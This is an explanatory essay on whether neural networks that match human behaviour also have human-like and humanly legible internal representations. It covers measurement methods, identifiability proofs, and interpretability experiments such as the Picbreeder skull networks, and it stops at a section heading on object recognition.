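# Whether AI systems that behave like humans also think in concepts humans can read

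## How behaviour, internal representations and legibility are compared

Neural networks trained on photographs, text and other records of human activity increasingly give the same answers as people, and some make the same mistakes. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and AI safety researchers have all asked how strongly this suggests that a network also represents the world internally much as a person does. If it does, people might be able to read those representations. Some researchers hope that training on human text will make even an AI system's motives readable.

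Suppose most people who glimpse a photograph of a cat in tall grass at dusk mistake it for a fox, and an image-recognition network also outputs "fox". The people and the network may both have relied on the pointed ears and reddish fur. Or the network's training pictures may have shown foxes in tall grass so often that the grass alone produced the answer. The shared mistake is consistent with both explanations. Even if the first is correct, a researcher who examines the network's internals may find nothing she could label "pointed ears", because the information is spread across thousands of numbers that each also help represent other things.

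The example contains two inferences. The first is from behavioural alignment to human-like internal representations. Behavioural alignment is how closely a model's outputs match people's choices, errors or judgements on the same items. (In AI safety, "alignment" usually means giving a system the goals and values that people intend, but here it means only a match.) Internal representations are the patterns of activity that stand for an input while the model processes it. The second inference is from human-like representations to legible ones. A representation is legible when a person can say what it stands for and predict both when it will be active and what changing it will do.

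Human-like behaviour does not guarantee human-like internal representations, and neither guarantees that humans can read those representations. A pocket calculator gives the same sums as a careful schoolchild, but it works in binary while the child works in columns of tens. An engineer can still read the calculator's entire circuit. A human brain is human-like by definition, yet neuroscientists still cannot read most of it.

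| | Legible | Not legible |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | A component that responds to dogs in pictures, grouped roughly as people group them, which an observer can name, predict and alter | Most of the activity in a human brain |
| Not human-like | The binary adding circuit in a pocket calculator | A code, spread over thousands of units, for regularities in the data that people do not notice |

A researcher who has established the row still has to go and find out the column.

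### Three levels of "the same"

Whether two systems "do the same thing" depends on the level of description. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels in 1982, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) restates them. The computational level is what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, including how it represents the problem. The implementational level is the physical machinery that runs the procedure. A calculator and a child who both add are the same at the computational level but differ at the other two.

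A person and a computer will always differ in their machinery, so the question is whether they use the same procedure. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, use Marr's terms to describe the concern that a model may match people at the computational level while relying on different representations, algorithms or search strategies. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, return the same sorted list for every input but use different steps. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use this pair to argue that similar outputs, including similar errors, are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. On this view, matching behaviour alone cannot establish that a model and a person use the same procedure.

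### What there is to find inside a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights fixed in training, and passes on a new list. Language models first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Later layers adjust the vectors based on the surrounding text. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the passage.

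A single number in the list, called a unit or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. A network can hold more features than it has units by giving each feature its own mixture of units, which researchers call superposition. A feature is therefore often a direction in the layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of units that rises when the input has some property. Someone who inspects units one at a time can miss such a feature.

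A common tool for finding features is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to test whether a given concept can be read out of it. The researcher runs, say, ten thousand sentences through the network, records one layer's activity for each, and trains the probe to tell past tense from present. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the layer carries information about tense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in language networks, including syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. But a probe finds only concepts that the researcher thought of and labelled beforehand, which biases the search towards human concepts.

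A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information it carries. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour (behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances), and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. A successful probe establishes only the first. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the kind of ink the printing factory had in stock. A driver uses only the information about the streets, so for the driver the map represents only the streets. A layer may likewise carry a good deal of information that the network does not use.

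The other tool, the sparse autoencoder, doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that expands a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training pushes nearly every entry to zero for any given input, so the network has to rebuild the activity from a handful of entries. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers try to name by looking at the inputs that activate it. By mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues also list its problems: some entries never activate, some are duplicates, single concepts can split across several entries, and entries change when training is repeated from a different random start. Because of this last problem, some of the concepts researchers find may come from the tool rather than the model.

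### Measuring behaviour

Accuracy is the obvious score and a poor one for this purpose. Two observers who each get 80% of a set of pictures right may fail on quite different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure called error consistency to catch this. An item counts as an agreement if both observers get it right or both get it wrong, and the score, Cohen's kappa, asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

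kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two observers agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail on the same pictures. For example, a person and a network might each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If the observed agreement is 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 12 pictures, compared with the 4 expected by chance. Geirhos and colleagues measured an average kappa of only 0.33 between pairs of people on pictures that gave one object's shape another object's surface texture.

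Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found that if the second observer copies the first on some fraction of items and otherwise responds independently with the same accuracy, kappa equals the fraction copied. In the worked example, it is as if the network had copied the person's success or failure on half the pictures.

Reading kappa as a copied fraction generally requires the person and the network to be equally accurate, a limitation that matters more as models improve. Suppose the person stays at 80% accuracy and the network rises to 95%. They must then disagree on at least 15% of the pictures, so observed agreement cannot exceed 85%. Agreement expected by chance is 77%, so kappa cannot exceed about 0.35, however human-like the network's remaining errors are. If one observer is perfect and the other is not, kappa is zero. A model can therefore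 look less human-like just because it has become better at the task. Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures that people get right exactly half the time, so that kappa can be read as a copied fraction whatever the model's accuracy.

They also showed that the score is noisy. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential benchmark. When they reanalysed published results, the general difference between humans and machines remained, but many reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant. Because kappa depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, a person who mistakes a cat for a fox and a network that mistakes it for a truck count as agreeing.

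Researchers studying language models must first decide what counts as behaviour. They can ask the model the same question they would ask a participant and read its answer. They can also use surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns the next word a lower probability, and treat high surprisal as the counterpart of slow reading. Shah and colleagues call such choices linking hypotheses and warn that a strong fit under one may weaken or vanish under another. A model may also fit the overall data well but miss the contrast between conditions that the psychologists designed their experiment to detect.

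### Measuring what is inside

Internal representations are harder to compare than behaviour, because the 2,000 units in a network layer can't be matched one to one with the 500 measured locations in a brain scan. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing relations. The researcher shows both systems the same pictures, say a robin, a sparrow and a lorry, and measures how much each system's activity differs between every pair of pictures. The robin and sparrow may produce nearly the same pattern, and the lorry a very different one. These differences form a table for each system, with 4,950 entries for 100 pictures. The similarity score is the correlation between the two tables.

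Human judgements can also supply one of the tables. In one dataset used in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025), four people arranged pictures on a flat surface, placing similar ones close together. The distances between the pictures formed the table to be compared with activity in visual areas of the brain. Representational alignment in this sense is how closely the arrangement of a model's representations matches the arrangement found in another model, a brain or human similarity judgements.

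The method ignores which units carry the structure. Rotating all of a layer's activity patterns together could change what every unit responds to, but the straight-line distances between patterns would stay the same. A system can therefore score highly whether its units can be named one by one or mean nothing individually, so the score is almost no evidence about legibility. The score also depends on the choice of pictures. If the set contains only animals and vehicles, almost any system that separates the two will score respectably.

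Neural alignment is how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same inputs. Neuroscientists often prefer to measure it by linear predictivity. When the inputs are pictures, the researcher uses some of them to find, for each recorded neuron or patch of brain, the weighted sum of the model's units that best reproduces its response. The researcher then keeps the weights fixed and tests the predictions on new pictures. This procedure ignores the rest of the model's activity, so a model can score well if a tenth of its activity predicts the brain well, however strange the other nine tenths are.

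The fitted weights also contribute to the measured similarity, and two studies suggest that they contribute a lot. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models to see which measures of internal similarity went along with similar behaviour. Linear predictivity did so only moderately. On one set of pictures it did not noticeably separate trained networks from untrained ones, a weakness in a measure meant to detect shared function. Measures that compare the overall shape of two sets of representations, without free reweighting, did better. But they can also mislead. In earlier work that the paper cites, researchers built artificial data that scored high on one of those measures, and on linear predictivity, without encoding the variables that the task required.

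In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether the network that best predicts a set of judgements is the one that produced them. They took 20 vision networks and fitted each one, by a linear transformation, to 4.5 million human judgements of which of three pictures is the odd one out. In each run, they used one fitted network to generate artificial judgements with a realistic amount of noise, then fitted all 20 networks afresh to see which predicted those judgements best. The procedure picked the wrong network more than a fifth of the time, even with millions of judgements. Random guessing would have been right in only one run out of 20, so the method does carry information, but a narrow win on such a test is weak evidence that the winning network is the one that resembles people.

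These scores mean little without a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that people's choices and brain recordings vary even when the same measurement is repeated. Avitan and Golan calculated one from an experiment in which 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets of pictures. For each triplet, they set one person aside and checked whether that person's choice matched the majority choice of the other 29. It did 67.8% of the time. A model that predicts 60% of individual choices has therefore covered more than three quarters of the distance between blind guessing, which is right one time in three, and the ceiling. For brain recordings, researchers estimate the ceiling by showing the same picture repeatedly, or to several people, and measuring how well one recording predicts another.

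This kind of ceiling treats all differences between people as noise. If two groups of participants sorted pictures on different principles, a model of the average could reach the ceiling without describing how any participant sorted them.

### Measuring legibility

Testing whether people can read a representation requires having someone try to read it, because scores for similarity to people don't measure this. In the usual design, an experimenter picks a feature and shows a volunteer some inputs that activate it strongly and some that do not. The volunteer writes down what the feature seems to respond to, then predicts whether it will be active for each of a set of new inputs, half of which activate it. A volunteer who has understood nothing about the feature scores about 50%.

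The test result depends heavily on how the new inputs are chosen. Suppose the inputs that activate a feature most strongly are all pictures of dogs, but the feature also responds, more weakly, to fur coats and shaggy carpets. The description "dog" passes easily if the test uses only the strongest inputs, but starts to fail if the test draws on the whole range. The volunteer may then arrive at "long fur", which is less obvious but more accurate.

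Legibility, as defined above, requires a description that lets people predict both when a feature is active and how the output will change when the feature is turned up or down inside the network. Yetman requires the same kind of intervention test for representations in general, because the practical way to learn whether a system can use a state is to alter it and check whether the resulting changes fit its supposed content. If removing a feature labelled "long fur" changes no answers about dogs, coats or carpets, either the label is wrong or the feature has no function.

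These tests do not measure whether people already have the concept. A volunteer can learn to predict a feature that tracks some statistical property of textures she had never noticed before, which makes the feature legible to her but not human-like. Legibility also depends on the reader. A radiologist may see at once what a feature in a medical network responds to, while a layperson sees grey blurs. Even if people can read the individual features, they may not understand the whole network. Geirhos and colleagues point to the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists have mapped essentially in full without fully understanding how it produces the worm's behaviour.

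### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, gives the extreme case of how far behaviour and internals can differ. It describes a machine for passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. A large team of programmers, with a great deal of time and money, lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats the search after every turn.

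For the full hour, the machine replies as sensibly as a person would to whatever the judge types, but it only retrieves stored replies, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its table is about as legible as a machine can be. Each row is an instruction, "after this conversation, type this sentence", and anybody can tell when a row will be used and what rewriting it would do. The machine belongs in the same cell as the pocket calculator.

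McDermott (2013) disputes the verdict on intelligence in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He argues that the table need not come from a team of clever writers. An automatic procedure could convert a working computational model of a mind into a table, as a kind of optimisation, and he sees no reason to deny that the table would have whatever mental states the model had. Even so, someone who inspected the finished table would find only rows, and would have to examine the program that filled them to find anything like a concept.

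The more damaging reply here concerns the machine's size. Block considers an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a conversation such a machine could cover within the limits of physics. Speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. Storage grows only with the device's volume, and signals take longer to fetch an answer in a bigger device. Even on the extremely generous assumption of one bit per Planck volume, a unit based on the smallest length scale in physics, the machine could cover only about 27 seconds of conversation. A store one mile in radius with a more realistic density would cover less than six.

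Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. That seems right, but it also limits what we can conclude from his machine here. The question here is how likely it is that the behaviour of actual networks is a good guide to their insides, and a device that cannot exist should not lower anyone's estimate of that by much.

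Real networks have limited capacity, so they cannot store an answer for every possible input and have to find regularities that cover many cases. Yetman compares a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 with a method of multiplying, which also works for 13 × 12. He cites Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of the board. After its makers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time in tests that included those games, which it could not have done by storing sequences.

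This pressure is limited, because large networks can memorise huge amounts of purely random data and so do not have to find structure in everything they are trained on. Sometimes they memorise first and find structure later. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, that began by storing answers, then acquired a general method, and finally discarded the stored answers.

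A general method need not be the human one. The most compact account of data that humans produced may run through something like the human procedure, which would support the first inference, but the need to save space does not guarantee this. Block imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles just as humans do. When psychologists of the two species compare notes, they find that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent. Networks with nearly identical outputs can provably differ in their mechanisms too.

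## Networks with nearly the same outputs and different internals

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked when two models that assign nearly the same probabilities must also have similar representations. Their proof concerns the last step inside a network, which turns internal activity into probabilities.

They describe a model by two functions. The embedding f turns an input x, such as a photograph or the text so far, into a list of M numbers. The unembedding g gives every possible output y, such as a label or the next token, its own list of M numbers. The model scores an output by the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

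p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all possible outputs y′)

Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and an output is likely when its arrow is long and points the same way as the input's. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, and so do ordinary image classifiers.

### What exactly equal outputs guarantee

Earlier work showed that if two such models give every output the same probability for every input, a single invertible linear map (a fixed combination of rotating, stretching and shearing) turns one model's embeddings into the other's. This result, called linear identifiability, requires a diversity condition, which is that the embeddings and unembeddings spread over all M dimensions rather than lie in a flat slice of the space. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and embeddings of around a thousand numbers, so it should meet the condition easily.

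The log probability of any output y minus that of a fixed reference output y₀ equals f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)), because the sum in the formula's denominator cancels. Each such difference measures the embedding f(x) along one direction, and M differences along linearly independent directions determine all M of its numbers. If two models always give the same differences, a single matrix converts one model's embedding into the other's for every input.

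This guarantee means that if a linear probe can recover tense from one model's embeddings, another linear probe can recover it from the other's. But a linear map need not preserve distances. Suppose that in one model the embedding of "robin" lies one unit from "sparrow" and, at right angles to that, two units from "lorry". If the other model's embeddings are the same but stretched tenfold along the line between the two birds, "robin" is ten units from "sparrow" and still two from "lorry". So even two models with identical outputs can score badly on representational similarity analysis, which compares distances.

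### Four labels on a compass

Separately trained networks never match exactly, so in practice the question is what nearly equal outputs imply about the networks' internals. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each output, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is measured in nats and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar embeddings. However small a threshold one picks, there are two models whose divergence falls below it but whose embeddings are far from being linear transformations of each other.

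A version of their construction fits on a compass. Take a classifier with four labels and embeddings of two numbers, so that everything lies on a plane. In model A, the arrow for "cat" points east, "dog" north, "lorry" west and "van" south, and each has length ρ. The embedding of every picture is an arrow of length 1 that points the same way as the picture's own label. The right label then scores ρ, the two labels at right angles to it score 0, and the opposite label scores −ρ. In model B, "dog" and "lorry" have swapped places, and so have the pictures of dogs and lorries. A picture of a cat produces these probabilities:

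| Label | Model A, ρ = 5 | Model B, ρ = 5 | Model A, ρ = 10 | Model B, ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 98.67% | 98.67% | 99.991% | 99.991% |
| Dog | 0.66% | 0.0045% | 0.0045% | 0.0000002% |
| Lorry | 0.0045% | 0.66% | 0.0000002% | 0.0045% |
| Van | 0.66% | 0.66% | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |

Model A puts cats beside dogs and lorries beside vans, roughly as a person would, though it also puts cats beside vans because each compass point has two neighbours. Model B puts cats opposite dogs and lorries opposite vans. No linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. In model A, the embeddings of a cat and a lorry point in opposite directions and add up to zero, as they still would after any linear map. In model B, they point east and north, so their sum is not zero.

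The KL divergence comes out the same for all four kinds of picture:

KL = ρ(1 − e<sup>−ρ</sup>) / (e<sup>ρ</sup> + 2 + e<sup>−ρ</sup>)

The KL divergence is about 0.033 nats at ρ = 5 and 0.00045 at ρ = 10. The embeddings are the same at both values, because only the label arrows grew. The two models' probabilities for "dog" differ by a factor of 148 at ρ = 5 and about 22,000 at ρ = 10. But the KL divergence weights that difference by a probability that shrinks exponentially as ρ grows, so it adds very little to the total.

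Both models also give the right label exactly the same probability, so they have the same training loss, which approaches zero as ρ grows. The loss therefore does not favor the arrangement with cats beside dogs. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of this kind and raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings, which is 1 when a linear map relates them perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

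This matters for comparisons with people because experimenters see only the answers people choose, not the log probabilities of the answers they reject. At ρ = 10, an experimenter would need about 22,000 responses to cat pictures from model A to expect a single "dog". It would be better to ask whether a cat is more like a dog or a lorry, because the models would give opposite answers if they answered from the distances between their embeddings. How much an experimenter can learn about internals from behaviour therefore depends on the behaviour she collects, and she can learn rather little from object naming.

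### From the theorem to trained networks

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar but less clean result in networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They restricted each embedding to two numbers to plot it. Pictures with the same label clustered together, and trucks and automobiles were consistently neighbours. But in one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

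This is not an instance of the theorem, because the two networks' outputs were not close. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, over 30 times the compass figure at ρ = 5. The pair does show that networks can perform equally well with different internal arrangements. But that difference may be partly due to the plotting, since placing ten categories on a plane forces arbitrary choices about which clusters sit side by side. An ordinary classifier has hundreds of dimensions in which to avoid those choices.

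Small values of what Nielsen and colleagues call the log-likelihood variance distance do guarantee similar internals. For each label, this measure rescales the two models' log probabilities to make them comparable and calculates how much the gap between them varies from input to input. It then repeats this with inputs and labels exchanged and takes the largest value. A label to which both models give almost no probability counts as much as the right answer. In the simulation above, this distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence approached zero.

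If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the count of numbers in each embedding. This limits dissimilarity only when ε is below 0.25 for embeddings of two numbers, or below 0.0005 for embeddings of 1,000. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, so the guarantee did not apply to it. Measured dissimilarity grew more slowly than the bound allows, but nobody could use the bound to certify a large language model today.

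The most encouraging result for convergence comes from a synthetic task in which Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to label points on a plane by their angle from the centre. They used five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, with 20 random starts for each, and kept the networks that were more than 90% accurate. Wider networks were closer together on the new distance, varied less from one start to the next and had more similar representations. This fits the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation as they grow. However, the networks were tiny, and their convergence with one another doesn't show that they would converge with people.

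### Elephants in the hidden layer

Nielsen and colleagues' results cover only the representation just before the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found that intermediate layers can vary even more without changing the output. They studied two-layer networks with no nonlinear step, which are simple enough to solve completely. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W₁, the second multiplies the result by W₂, and only the product W₂W₁ affects the output. Doubling all the activity in the hidden layer and halving the second layer's weights therefore leaves the output unchanged. Any invertible matrix can also be inserted after the first layer, as long as the second layer undoes it. The hidden layer can even carry information irrelevant to the task, provided the second layer cancels it.

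Braun and colleagues derived equations for every optimal solution. They used these equations on a network that had learned to link items to positions in a hierarchy, and picked weights that solved the task perfectly but arranged the hidden representations of the items in the shape of an elephant. The extensive structure in that layer was unrelated to the hierarchy.

The finding also undermines common measures of similarity between networks. When Braun and colleagues let the weights drift randomly among solutions to one task, scores from representational similarity analysis rose and fell unpredictably, even though the network still computed the same function. Linear predictivity depended mainly on the type of solution, and much less on whether two networks computed the same function.

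Networks with the same outputs can differ in which items their hidden layers treat as similar. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights removes this difference, but requiring better performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. The networks least affected by weight noise keep their hidden activity and outgoing weights small, and the training data fully determine which items their hidden layers treat as similar. Braun and colleagues suggest that this may explain why artificial and biological networks sometimes agree. Synapses are noisy, and common training methods favour small weights, so both kinds of network may be under pressure to drop whatever the task does not need. If so, a match between a model and a brain is evidence of a shared pressure as well as a shared task.

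They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted it so that its hidden activity for 1,024 pictures resembled an image of two elephants, without changing its answer to any picture in the training set. Finding this adjustment took a deliberate search, whereas ordinary training from small initial weights had given the network representations that grouped the digits sensibly.

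### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour for that pixel. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every input it can receive. Each unit inside the network can also be shown as a picture, by plotting its activity at every position.

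The first skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more, and the software mutated and recombined the networks that generated the chosen pictures to produce the next 15. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to continue from. The networks started small and occasionally gained units and connections. Visitors had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything like a skull.

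Kumar and colleagues made the other skull by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the network's weights slightly to reduce its error. They rewrote the Picbreeder network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The resulting picture looks identical to the original.

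The two networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network uses only 24 distinct patterns. In the gradient-trained network, the units show irregular patterns, few of which resemble any part of a skull, and symmetry appears only at the final output.

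The researchers then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and another makes an eye wink. In the gradient-trained network, every weight they tried smeared or distorted the skull. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the Picbreeder apple swings the stem from side to side, while weights in its gradient-trained copy tend to change the stem, body and colour together.

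Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured when the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces. For example, suppose one network multiplies the distance of x from zero by a single weight, while another uses separate weights to the left and right of zero. Both draw the same V-shaped graph when all the weights are 1. Increasing one weight makes the first network's V steeper on both sides, but the second's steeper on only one. A representation is entangled when the same parts of the network control features that should vary independently, such as the apple's stem and colour. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both fracture and entanglement, in large models as well as small ones.

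By the definition of legibility used here, the Picbreeder skull is largely legible and its copy is not, though this is based on what the researchers could see in the pictures, not on a test with volunteers. Kumar and colleagues offer an analogy, which they call imperfect, in which the Picbreeder network is like a human brain and the copy is like a language model trained to imitate the brain's outputs. The analogy fits in one respect, because the copy was trained only on the finished picture and not on the choices that led to it. But human text often shows intermediate steps, in worked examples, corrections and explanations for beginners, so a language model has more to learn from than the copy did.

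### Objections and later tests

The experiment is very small. Each network learned a single picture, and all 65,536 of its pixels were in the training data, so a network could draw the left and right halves separately without performing any worse. If a network with limited capacity had to draw a million skulls, it could save a lot of that capacity by representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation, and propose testing this by training on growing numbers of skulls. They doubt that more data would help at the frontiers of knowledge, where examples are always scarce.

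Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is also indirect. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three tries, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used separate procedures for the same addition. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but they reply that it may have unified the procedures or may just have enough of them to cover every case. Both are possible, so neither success nor failure on such questions can test the hypothesis decisively, and researchers have to examine the models' internals.

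Because their other analyses looked at single units, Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the gradient-trained skull network is tidy along directions that combine many units. They replotted each layer along its main directions of variation and changed many weights at once in random directions. The disorder remained, and the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways. Networks with a more standard type of unit looked fractured too.

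The strongest evidence that fracture is not inevitable comes from attempts to avoid it. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset most of its weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Some of its units became symmetric, although training never recovered the original solution. They also started from dense networks and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, which in one case cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left more regular patterns. To score the results, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. Standard pruning methods scored zero on the skull, butterfly and apple. Removing duplicates scored 0.05 to 0.07 at first, and more with better optimisers, but only at certain depths that varied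 by picture. The score is crude, because a weight that does nothing would pass.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach. They trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first both for drawing the right butterfly and for being easy to compress. The first network's units became visibly more regular, while its picture stayed nearly identical. They also tested the method on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, as it learned division in clock-face arithmetic. With standard training, one run fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. Adding the compression reward made the median run about 12 times faster. Even without that reward, regular internal patterns had formed gradually before the network could solve new problems, so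 ordinary gradient descent can reach an orderly solution when the task rewards one. Two members of the team, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull study, so this revision comes from people sympathetic to the original hypothesis.

It is less clear how much the human visitors contributed. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the pictures. The rerun produced a skull network that was less fractured than the gradient-trained one but had no weights that cleanly opened a mouth or closed an eye. Breeding without a target may account for part of the order and human taste for the rest, but one skull network is weak evidence for either.

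The clearest counterexample is in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small transformers to predict sequences generated jointly by five hidden processes. Each token combined one output from each process under an arbitrary code, so the data gave no explicit sign that there were five. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The networks used about 10, with a separate set of directions for each process, and larger networks with room for all 242 did much the same. When the researchers linked the processes so that tracking them separately made predictions somewhat less accurate, the networks still learned the separate version first and added the missing detail later.

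This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency towards entanglement. But the data came from processes designed to be separable, which human concepts mostly are not. The experiment also did not test for fracture, where a network fails to reuse one piece of knowledge wherever it applies.

Networks with identical outputs can behave differently after further training if their internals differ. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on the right half of a V-shaped graph, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one. They then checked the left half, which the retraining had not included. Networks built by hand to represent the symmetry a single time preserved the left half much better than networks trained from scratch. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over their gradient-trained copies.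 However, a large enough jump in slope could break the unified representation too. The results suggest that a better behavioural test would be to teach a model and a person something new and compare what else changes.

### What an existence proof leaves open

The compass models show that networks can have nearly equal outputs without having similar representations, but not how often ordinary training produces such pairs. None of the demonstrations above includes two ordinarily trained networks with nearly identical outputs and unrelated internals. Nielsen and colleagues chose the positions on the compass, and Braun and colleagues searched for their elephant examples. The CIFAR-10 networks came from ordinary training, but their outputs differed substantially.

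Training may also favour a few of the many possible solutions. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) gives a theorem for deep linear networks, the same family that permits the elephants. The random noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each adjustment from a small batch of examples, acts as an extra penalty. At the minimum of the loss with that penalty included, two networks have the same representation up to rotation and scaling, even if their architectures differ. Nobody has shown that this holds for the nonlinear networks in use, but if it did, it would be a strong reason to expect convergence. Networks can also converge on solutions that aren't the obvious ones. In *Learning the identity* (2026), simple networks only had to return their input unchanged. Their layers often did something other than pass the input along, yet the same kinds of solution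 recurred from different random starts.

A human brain is in none of these model classes. Linear identifiability applies to two models that both compute probabilities from the dot product of an embedding and an unembedding, with the same number of dimensions, and nobody has shown that people choose answers that way. So even if a network matched a person's choice probabilities exactly on every possible question, the theorem would not imply that the two represent anything alike. The convergence results don't apply either, because they concern networks that share a training procedure, and brains do not learn by the procedure in the theorem. Experiments that compare people and networks directly are needed to test whether they have converged, and researchers have run more of these on recognising objects in pictures than on any other task.

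## Object recognition in models of increasing size

For some years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted brain activity better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, trace this back to work by Yamins and colleagues a year after the network AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex do. A chain of visual areas runs from V1, where many neurons respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to IT, where neurons respond to more complex things, such as faces and whole objects. Nobody had trained the networks on brain data, so the match seemed to come from learning to recognise objects. If the match kept improving as models grew, it would become safer to infer human-like internals from human-like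 behaviour.

### Why hard tasks might leave few solutions

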